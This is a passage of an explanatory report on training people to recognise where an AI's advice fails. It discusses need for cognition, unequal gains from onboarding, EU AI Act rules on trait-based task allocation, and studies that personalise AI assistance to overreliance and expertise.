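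Need for cognition could also affect how well people learn where an AI fails. Cau and Spano describe a 2022 nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw explanations without recommendations and had to reach their own conclusions. People with a high need for cognition learned more than those with a low need. Onboarding that asks trainees to work out the AI's weaknesses from examples, as Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag's did, might also favor effortful thinkers. Giving everyone a short written rule would remove much of that work, so the trait should matter less.

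## Fairness when training helps some users more than others

If onboarding helps people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, the advisers who gain most from it may be those who already make the fewest mistakes. Public health researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality, a gap that widens because an intervention helps the better-placed group more. They have mostly studied it by comparing richer and poorer people.

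### From smoking campaigns to AI advice

The idea grew out of the "inverse care law", proposed by the doctor Julian Tudor Hart in 1971, which says that the people who most need medical care are the least likely to get it. In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (2013), Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues brought together 12 systematic reviews to see whether programs outside healthcare had similar effects. Media campaigns against smoking and workplace smoking bans tended to widen the gap between people of higher and lower socioeconomic status. Raising the price of tobacco narrowed the gap when status was measured by occupation or income, but not when it was measured by education.

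Their evidence includes three findings, each from a single study, on folic acid, a vitamin that women take around pregnancy to prevent birth defects. A national media campaign widened the gap in who took it. The gap did not widen when the campaign included an extra targeted component, and free supplements narrowed it.

Lorenc and colleagues tentatively concluded that programs are more likely to widen gaps if they ask individuals to change their behavior than if they change prices, resources or working conditions. In their 2009 book chapter, *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities*, White, Adams and Heywood also suggest that reliance on voluntary behavior change may partly explain why gaps widen. Onboarding relies heavily on voluntary change, since it gives the farm adviser a rule and leaves them to apply it 200 times a day. Software that sent every blurred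 photograph to a specialist would be more like the free supplements.

This is a reason to check for unequal effects, but not to assume them. In the overview by Lorenc and colleagues, teaching parents about home safety did not widen the gap in any of 16 analyses and narrowed it in three, although some of the programs also handed out safety equipment. A later review of reviews, *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, found that some policies narrowed gaps, some widened them and some made no difference. None of this research compared people by need for cognition.

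Gaps can also arise before anyone applies a rule. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* describes a model by Veinot and colleagues that distinguishes inequality in access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. Suppose a rule raises accuracy by 10 points for anyone who keeps applying it. If 80 percent of one group take the course and three-quarters of those still apply the rule a month later, the group gains 6 points on average. If the figures for another group are 60 percent and one half, it gains 3 points, even though the rule works equally well for everyone who uses it. Experiments on onboarding don't measure this difference, because they train every participant and test them soon afterwards.

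Inequalities do not always build up from one stage to the next. *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors*, a review of 88 studies, found that younger and better-off people were generally more likely to take up health apps, but did not engage with them more or benefit more.

Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI assistance in their meal-planning experiment. They regarded people with a high need for cognition as already privileged, and checked whether cognitive forcing increased their advantage over others. They noted that audits for unequal effects had mostly examined algorithms, and less often the design of human-AI interaction.

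Lorenc and colleagues point out that an unequal effect produces an intervention-generated inequality only if the group that gains less started behind or level. For example, several ethnic minorities in Britain smoke less than the white population, so a program that reduced smoking most among white people would not widen a health gap at those minorities' expense.

In the meal-planning experiment, the initial gap between the groups depends on which meals are counted. With plain explanations, almost nobody in either group got a fully correct answer when the AI was wrong, but over all meals the high group led by 44 percent to 25. Forcing changed these figures to 43 and 21 percent, so the gap grew from 19 to 22 points without either group improving. The standard error of that 3-point change is about 7 points, so it is poor evidence that the gap widened.

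### Three outcomes with a higher average

Suppose half of a region's farm advisers diagnose 80 percent of leaves correctly and the other half 70 percent. Training could then have any of these results:

| | Group ahead (80% before) | Group behind (70% before) | Gap (10 points before) | Average adviser (75% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups gain | 90% | 74% | 16 points | 82% |
| Only the group ahead gains | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
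| One group gains and the other loses | 90% | 66% | 24 points | 78% |

All three would look like successes in a study that reported only the average. The last row shows a crossover interaction, which could happen if onboarding taught novices a rule that only suits experts.

### Who has a claim on the gains

One view is that the wider gap is acceptable when both groups gain, because nobody is worse off. Withholding the training would keep the gap at 10 points, but the less accurate group would miss out on a 4-point gain in accuracy and get nothing in return.

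However, people can become worse off even as their accuracy rises. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for applying the EU's AI law, describes a scheduling system that gives the most important shifts to the highest-performing workers. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and less variable pay. If an employer set advisers' pay by how their accuracy compared with the average, the group that was behind would fall from 5 points below average to 8 points below, and might earn less even though its work had improved.

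Others hold that designers owe most to the people who start behind. They might prefer a different course that raised the two groups to 82 and 78 percent, although the average adviser would reach 80 percent instead of 82. Compared with the course that produced the wider gap, the group behind would score 4 points higher and the group ahead 8 points lower. Whether this course is better depends on how much more a gain matters to someone who is struggling.

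This view also requires designers to know which users are behind, but a user can be behind on one of the three traits and ahead on another. An experienced adviser who dislikes effortful thinking is ahead in expertise but behind in need for cognition. A novice may be badly overconfident and still enjoy hard problems.

Both views concern fairness between advisers, but a wrong diagnosis costs the farmer a crop. A third view therefore puts the people who bear the errors first, such as farmers, patients and loan applicants. What matters to them is how many cases each group of users handles. Suppose the less accurate advisers see three-quarters of the leaves:

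| | Average adviser | Average leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 72.5% |
| Both gain, gap widens (90% and 74%) | 82% | 78% |
| Both gain, gap narrows (82% and 78%) | 80% | 79% |
| One gains, the other loses (90% and 66%) | 78% | 72% |

Here the course that narrows the gap is slightly better for farmers. The course that harms the less accurate group is worse for farmers than no training, even though it makes the average adviser 3 points more accurate. But if the two groups handled equal numbers of leaves, the course that produced 90 and 74 percent would be best for farmers, and it would remain best unless the less accurate group handled more than two-thirds of the work.

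Putting farmers first therefore doesn't always favor a narrow gap between advisers, though it may if the least accurate advisers work in the poorest districts, because the gap between advisers then becomes a gap between farmers. This third view has the strongest claim in jobs like diagnosis, where the people harmed by mistakes don't choose the training or, usually, the person who received it. It is weaker when people use AI for themselves, for instance to practise fractions.

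### A gap that narrows on average and widens where the AI fails

Good evidence shows that AI assistance can narrow gaps between workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company was introducing an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

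These agents used the assistant in real work, without being taught when it makes errors. The averages combine results from good and bad suggestions, so they can't show which agents were better at catching the bad ones. In Kim and colleagues' small study of brain scans, the inexperienced readers gained the most from the AI's correct marks but were also misled the most by its wrong ones.

Low skill can cause both effects. People with little skill make more mistakes that a good suggestion can correct, and they are less able to recognize a bad one. Since most suggestions are good, the first effect outweighs the second on average.

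In the earlier worked example, the expert ignores the AI before onboarding, while the novice always follows it. After onboarding, both follow it only in the region where it is reliable.

| Accuracy | Without AI | With AI, before onboarding | With AI, after onboarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, all cases | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Novice, all cases | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| **Gap, all cases** | 25 points | 1 point | 5 points |
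| Expert, failure region | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Novice, failure region | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| **Gap, failure region** | 25 points | 45 points | 25 points |

The AI almost closes the overall gap but widens the gap in the failure region from 25 to 45 points, because the novice now copies the AI's answers even though they are worse than the novice's own. Onboarding reverses both changes, so the overall gap widens again and the gap in the failure region narrows.

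An audit of overall accuracy would find the gap five times as large after onboarding as just before it, but only a fifth as large as before people had the AI. For a farmer with a blurred photograph and an inexperienced adviser, onboarding raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40 to 60 percent. Researchers who audit onboarding for fairness should therefore report results for the failure region separately and compare the results with how people did before they had the AI.

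### Labelling people by trait

Employers could respond to unequal gains by giving people different training or software according to their traits. Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter interventions for people with a low need for cognition, partly because those participants did not like or trust the forcing designs any less than the plain ones. But the participants gave these ratings after a few minutes of an online task. With the 30-second delay, an adviser who sorts 200 photographs a day would spend up to 100 minutes waiting. If the employer pays by the photograph, advisers who are given the delay because of their questionnaire answers could earn less.

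Workers may not feel free to refuse a personality questionnaire from their employer. Those who answer have a reason to claim that they enjoy hard problems, which makes the scores less useful. Software could instead guess a worker's need for cognition from how quickly they click, but the worker might not know they had been labeled.

The label "low need for cognition" can do harm because a manager may take it to mean lazy or unintelligent, although the trait is only weakly related to reasoning ability. Some labels will also be wrong. If 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and scores follow a bell curve, about 15 percent of people will score on the wrong side of the median.

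Translation can make this worse for whole groups. A questionnaire is comparable across languages and cultures only if people with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers, which psychologists call measurement invariance. If a translation makes two of six statements sound more demanding, and people rate themselves one point lower on each, their average score drops by a third of a point. With a standard deviation of 0.7, 68 percent of that language group would then fall below a cut-off that should have divided it in half. Norms of modesty could have the same effect even if the translation is accurate. Buçinca and colleagues recruited only residents of the United States, so their median would be a poor cut-off for advisers elsewhere.

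Sorting people by their mistakes on practice cases avoids some of these problems. An adviser can see why they got extra training, dispute the marking, and leave the group by improving.

### Trait-based task allocation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI at work as high-risk, meaning they are allowed but carry duties such as human oversight. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that such systems are classed as high-risk because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers.

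An AI system that sent blurred photographs only to advisers with a high need for cognition would seem to fit this wording exactly. The Commission's examples include a similar one, a law firm's system that scores lawyers on their working habits and uses the scores to assign clients' cases.

Adding a human supervisor would not take such a system off the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Providers can claim an exemption for some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behavior or performance at work. Software that inferred advisers' need for cognition from their clicks would almost certainly count as profiling.

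The legal status of systems that adapt only the training is less certain. The Commission's examples place a system outside the high-risk category if it assesses employees' progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to them. In another example, a tool that helps new employees settle in may be high-risk if it monitors workers or feeds into performance evaluations. By analogy, a program that chose practice photographs for each adviser would probably avoid the high-risk duties if it kept the results private, but might not if it reported scores to managers. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates learning in vocational training institutions, including when the results are used to steer how people learn, so the same program could be high-risk at an agricultural college.

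These duties do not apply yet. Benefits Canada gave their starting date as August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved it to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Benefits Canada reports that once the duties apply, employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before starting to use a high-risk system.

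The amended Act separately requires organizations to support their staff's AI literacy, and this duty already applies. They must take account of employees' technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and consider the people they will use the AI on, such as the farmers. But the Act does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy, so an employer could comply with a course that left some advisers no better at spotting the AI's errors.

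## Fitting the training to the user

If a course leaves some advisers no better at spotting an AI's errors, their employer could give them a different one. This is worthwhile only if people who gain little from the first course would gain more from the second. Educational psychologists have looked for patterns of this kind since the mid-1960s.

### Teaching that helps beginners and hinders experts

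Psychologists call such a pattern an aptitude-treatment interaction. An aptitude is any characteristic of the learner, such as prior knowledge or anxiety, and a treatment is a way of teaching. It is moderation under another name. In the simplest model, the advantage of one method over another changes steadily with the aptitude A:

advantage of the first method = b + c × A

If c is zero, the same method is best for everyone. Otherwise the advantage changes sign at A = −b ÷ c. A teacher needs two methods only if real learners fall on both sides of that point.

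In *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the early research and found few interactions consistent enough to guide teaching. Many studies were too small to detect interactions, and those found in one classroom often did not appear in another.

Prior knowledge has predicted which teaching suits a learner better than most aptitudes have. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviewed experiments in which the best teaching method depended on how much learners already knew. Detailed guidance helps beginners because they can't yet organize a problem for themselves. Skilled learners may learn less with such guidance than without it, because they spend effort reconciling it with what they know. The list of visible features helped residents diagnose skin conditions but hindered dermatologists,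 perhaps for a similar reason.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of this effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. On average, beginners learned more when they got more help, and advanced learners learned more when they got less. The studies had about 100 participants each, so most could have detected only a large interaction between expertise and help.

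Given this evidence, a user's knowledge of the task is a more promising basis for adapting onboarding than a personality trait. A new farm adviser might need a dozen blurred photographs with the signs of disease pointed out, while a plant pathologist might do better with one sentence about blur. But neither Mozannar and colleagues nor Stringham and colleagues compared such courses in their onboarding experiments.

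### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

One experiment gives the clearest evidence that a design can suit some AI users better than others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had 455 online participants make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes abstained. All of the AI's advice was sound, so there was no error boundary to teach.

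For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise them when its input was likely to help. For two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session, this group saw only the message "No advice available". On the last two decisions, the AI recommended an option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers recorded how often people in each group switched to it:

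| Accepted the later advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the people who scored highest on a short questionnaire about their financial skills. The interaction was significant (p = 0.016), and remained so when the researchers used the full scores instead of splitting people into two groups (p = 0.032). The changes within each group are less certain. Without statistical adjustment, the rise among experts is about 1.8 times its standard error and the fall among the others is about 1.3 times its standard error, so neither would be significant alone.

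The model with full scores also gives the point where the design stops harming acceptance and starts helping it. On the log-odds scale, its estimate is:

effect of abstention = −1.606 + 0.500 × self-rated expertise

This is zero at a score of about 3.2, which was also the sample average. The design might therefore suit roughly the more confident half of users, not just the top quarter, though the estimate is imprecise.

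People's confidence in their skill seems to matter more here than the skill itself. When Wolczynski and colleagues replaced self-rated expertise with the accuracy of people's first answers, they found no significant interaction.

When experts' first answers were wrong, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted the AI's advice. Before the AI first abstained, experts in the two groups accepted advice in these cases at similar rates, 61 percent with the abstaining AI and 57 percent with the other. Afterwards, the rates were 67 and 41 percent.

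The paper attributes the decline to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own view. Experts with the abstaining AI did report less mental effort (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale), but the paper's analysis attributes only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance to this difference.

Another possibility is that the advice annoyed experts. On two decisions, the AI that always advised recommended a different good option even if the participant had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that experts who received more conflicting recommendations accepted less advice later, but the study had so few experts that they could have missed such an effect.

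Accepting more advice also doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Each decision had two equally good options, so a person could accept the advice without improving their answer. An exploratory analysis did find that abstention improved the experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's (p = 0.036). But if the AI makes mistakes, a design that makes experts more receptive could also lead them to accept more wrong advice.

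The classifier abstained at random, so a missing label gave the adviser no information about the photograph. People might respond differently to a system that abstains where it is weak. A classifier that left blurred photographs unlabelled would be applying the error boundary for the adviser. The labels it did give would be more accurate, and a missing label would be a sign to look closely.

### What targeting is worth

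Suppose a quarter of a company's staff are self-rated experts and the experiment's estimates apply to them. The company can give the abstaining AI to everyone, to nobody, or to the people a test identifies as experts. The change in average acceptance is:

change = p × s × E + (1 − p) × f × N

Here p is the share of experts among staff, E is the design's effect on experts (+15.1 points), and N is its effect on everyone else (−5.3 points). The test identifies a share s of the experts and wrongly classifies a share f of the others as experts.

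| Who gets the abstaining AI | s | f | Change in average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | −0.2 points |
| Experts only | 1 | 0 | +3.8 points |
| People flagged by an imperfect test | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.8 points |

If a trial reported only the average result, the design would appear to have no effect. Giving it to the people it helps adds 3.8 points, and using a mediocre test to identify them achieves about half of that gain.

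Targeting has this value because the effects on the two groups have opposite signs. If the design helped experts and harmed everyone else, perfect targeting would beat the best single policy by p × E or (1 − p) × |N|, whichever is smaller. If it helped both groups, even by very different amounts, the company should give it to everyone. The same reasoning applies to choosing between two courses, where E and N are how much better one course is than the other for each group.

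An imperfect test can be worse than no test. If half the staff were experts, giving everyone the abstaining AI would raise acceptance by 4.9 points, while using the test from the table to decide who gets it would raise acceptance by 4.8. The test would protect most of the non-experts, but it would also keep the abstaining AI from 30 percent of the experts.

The case for targeting also depends on the 5.3-point fall among non-experts, which is the least certain number in the experiment. If the true effect on them were zero, a company with 25 percent experts would gain 3.8 points by giving the design to everyone but only 2.6 by using the test.

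### Software that adapts to need for cognition

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that chooses how to help each user on each question. It could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation that appeared only if the user clicked. Participants had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as someone who wanted to become more flexible.

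The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from data which actions earn the most reward. It sorted questions into 64 situations according to their topic, whether the AI was right, and the user's need for cognition, initial skill and record on that topic. The researchers first collected answers from 142 people who received the different kinds of help largely at random. From these answers, the system estimated the value of each kind of help in each situation. The reward was:

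reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without AI

With λ = 0, the system cares only about the current answer. With λ = 1, it cares only about what the person learns.

The researchers then tested the system in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people were more accurate with the version designed for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation with an explanation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75 percent of answers right with this version, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone and 59 percent for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition got 77 percent right, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone.

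The version designed for learning did less well. It did not teach people significantly more than constant recommendations did in either experiment. It beat the accuracy version only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

Adapting to the user may explain little of the gain in accuracy. In the experiments, the variable that Harvard's engineering school describes as the AI's confidence recorded whether the AI was actually right. The system could therefore identify and withhold wrong recommendations, which no real system can do reliably.

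The kinds of help that worked best for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition (p = 0.10). Buçinca and colleagues also had no comparison group whose system responded to the AI's errors but ignored need for cognition. The experiments therefore can't show that measuring the trait improved anyone's accuracy.

Among the first 142 people, those with a high need for cognition clicked to see a recommendation 52 percent of the time when it was available on request, compared with 21 percent for those with a low need. Shaw and Nave found the opposite, that people who enjoy thinking consulted a chatbot less. Perhaps such people prefer to solve a puzzle alone but are curious about a second opinion on exercise plans. Software that used the trait to predict who would ask for advice might therefore be accurate for some tasks but not others.

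### Explanations that open by themselves

People who dislike effortful thinking may not open an explanation that would help them. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports that students with a lower need for cognition paid less attention to a tutoring system's explanations of its hints. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tried to increase that attention among students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. They chose this group because earlier work had found that less conscientious students learned more with the explanations, while more conscientious students learned less.

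The system taught an algorithm for solving problems with many constraints. In the adapted version, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message asked them to keep reading.

| | Adapted version (20 students) | Original version (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Read past the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34 seconds | 7 seconds |
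| Share of possible improvement achieved on the test | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The pages that opened automatically probably made most of the difference, because seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it. The difference in learning was statistically significant, but at nearly three standard deviations it is implausibly large for half a minute of reading per hint and needs replication in a bigger sample. Reading time and learning were correlated (0.5), but two students in the original group read far more than the others and learned very little.

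Bahel and colleagues didn't include students with a high need for cognition, so the adapted version might have helped those students just as much. The researchers selected the students by questionnaire, and the system did not detect their traits. The students also didn't have to reject wrong hints. The study supports making explanations hard to miss, but it provides no evidence about who would use what they had been taught about when an AI is likely to be wrong.

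### Adapting to how people treat wrong advice

Software can also observe whether users follow bad advice, so it doesn't have to ask about their personality. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by working through a list of rules. In the second of two experiments, 316 people spent 20 minutes doing this. The researchers labelled the half who most often followed wrong or second-best advice "overreliers".

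People who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes were significantly more likely to overrely on it in the last ten. The published statistics imply that roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same half of the group, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Need for cognition predicted who overrelied only weakly, and the effect was not statistically significant.

In an exploratory analysis of people who received several kinds of help under time pressure, overreliers got 55 percent of hard questions right when they saw the advice immediately and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The other participants were about equally accurate either way, but faster when they saw it immediately.

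In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) looked for a quicker way to identify overreliers. They used probe questions, for which the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. In a study of 147 participants, two probe questions were enough to classify people with 92 percent accuracy. Adding need for cognition, openness, response time or overall reliance on the AI did not improve accuracy.

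The 92 percent figure probably overstates how well the probes predict later behavior. The researchers checked the probes against overreliance in the first half of the session, when participants also answered them. If the probes counted towards that measure, some of the agreement was guaranteed.

The researchers then tested a fitted design on 526 people. After two probes, overreliers saw recommendations only when the AI was certain. The others saw one on every question, but had to answer first if the question was easy and the AI was certain. As in the exercise experiments, the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong. The table shows how far people's accuracy was above or below the AI's own, in percentage points:

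| Design | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Each group gets the other's design | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always shown first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Fitting the design to the user significantly helped overreliers but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It also slowed the others to 51 seconds per question, compared with 44 when they always saw the recommendation first.

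Going by the published averages, sorting people seems to have been unnecessary. With uncertain advice withheld, overreliers scored 3 points above the AI, and the others scored 8 points above it when they were deliberately swapped into this design. If everyone had received it, the average would have been about 6 points above the AI instead of the 4 achieved by fitting, and people would have averaged about 37 seconds per question instead of 42. The accuracy differences among the others may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the best design differs between groups, as it would have to for targeting to be worthwhile.

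### Questionnaires and test cases

A one-minute questionnaire can sort people before they start work, but need for cognition has not reliably predicted overreliance. In their 2025 paper, Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliers scored significantly lower on need for cognition in the first experiment (p = 0.038) but not in the second (p = 0.13). Overreliers in the second experiment had lower scores for actively open-minded thinking, a trait associated with less accurate feedback in Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI-written plans.

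Questionnaires are more useful when the relevant trait is what people believe about themselves. Self-rated expertise, but not accuracy, predicted who would respond well to an AI that abstains. Test cases are better for finding out who follows an AI's errors, because they measure the behavior itself. They also avoid some of the objections to labelling workers by personality.

Two test cases are few, however. Suppose overreliers follow 70 percent of wrong labels on blurred photographs and other advisers follow 20 percent:

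| Who gets flagged | Overreliers flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who follows at least one of two wrong labels | 91% | 36% |
| Anyone who follows both of two wrong labels | 49% | 4% |
| Anyone who follows at least three of five wrong labels | 84% | 6% |

An adviser who rejects every label would get a perfect score on a test that has only wrong labels, so the test also needs correct ones, on both sharp and blurred photographs. It should record the adviser's own answer before showing each label. In real work, planted errors could do harm if nobody corrected them in time. People may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Swaroop and colleagues note that a doctor would know that a patient was fake.

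Testing people once at the start may not be enough, because the help they get changes how they use the AI. In the 2025 experiment with 526 people, participants who were not overreliers followed 41 percent of the AI's wrong answers after the fitted design, compared with 18 percent after a random mix. The fitted design showed them a recommendation on every question, which may have discouraged them from learning to check it.

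Software can instead keep adjusting as people work. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, developed a tool that tries different forms of support on each person and learns which work best. Its advantage over a single policy for everyone depends on how people's expertise varies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adapted an AI's help to changes in each user's trust over 30 decisions, which improved accuracy by up to 20 percent. Forcing users to pause at times that depended on their trust also reduced overreliance. Both approaches can correct an early mistake about a user, but they need some measure of success, which a farm adviser who never learns whether a diagnosis was right can't provide.

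### Matching remedies to failures

A good set of test cases can distinguish three reasons why advisers fail to act on a boundary they were taught. They may reject labels everywhere, defer when their own answer is better, or know the rule and have the skill but not do the work.

| Failure | Sign on the test cases | Possible remedy | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket discounting | Keeps wrong answers when the AI is right on sharp photographs | An AI that advises selectively | Yes, but only with sound advice |
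| Blanket discounting | Same | Showing the adviser's results next to the AI's on sharp photographs | Not as part of onboarding |
| Unwarranted deference | Gives up right answers on blurred photographs | Withholding labels where the AI is unreliable | Yes, but the software knew when the AI was wrong |
| Unwarranted deference | Same | Asking for a diagnosis before showing the label | Yes, but the result for overreliers is exploratory |
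| Unspent effort | Rejects wrong labels but gives hasty wrong answers | Opening explanations automatically | Yes, in a small study without wrong advice |
| Unspent effort | Same | Payment and feedback | Yes, but not as a remedy for particular people |

A remedy that doesn't suit the adviser could make things worse. An adviser who already rejects too many correct labels would gain little from having to diagnose every leaf before seeing the AI's label, because committing to an answer may make them more reluctant to change it. A deferential adviser may lose help they need if the AI abstains, especially if they are less accurate than the classifier even on blurred photographs.

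Lack of effort is the hardest failure to identify, because a careless adviser and an unskilled one can give the same wrong answers. To tell them apart, the trainer could have both diagnose another set of blurred photographs with plenty of time and a reward for each correct answer. An adviser who improves already had the skill and needs a reason to use it, such as feedback or shorter queues. One who doesn't improve needs lessons in plant disease, not more training about the classifier.
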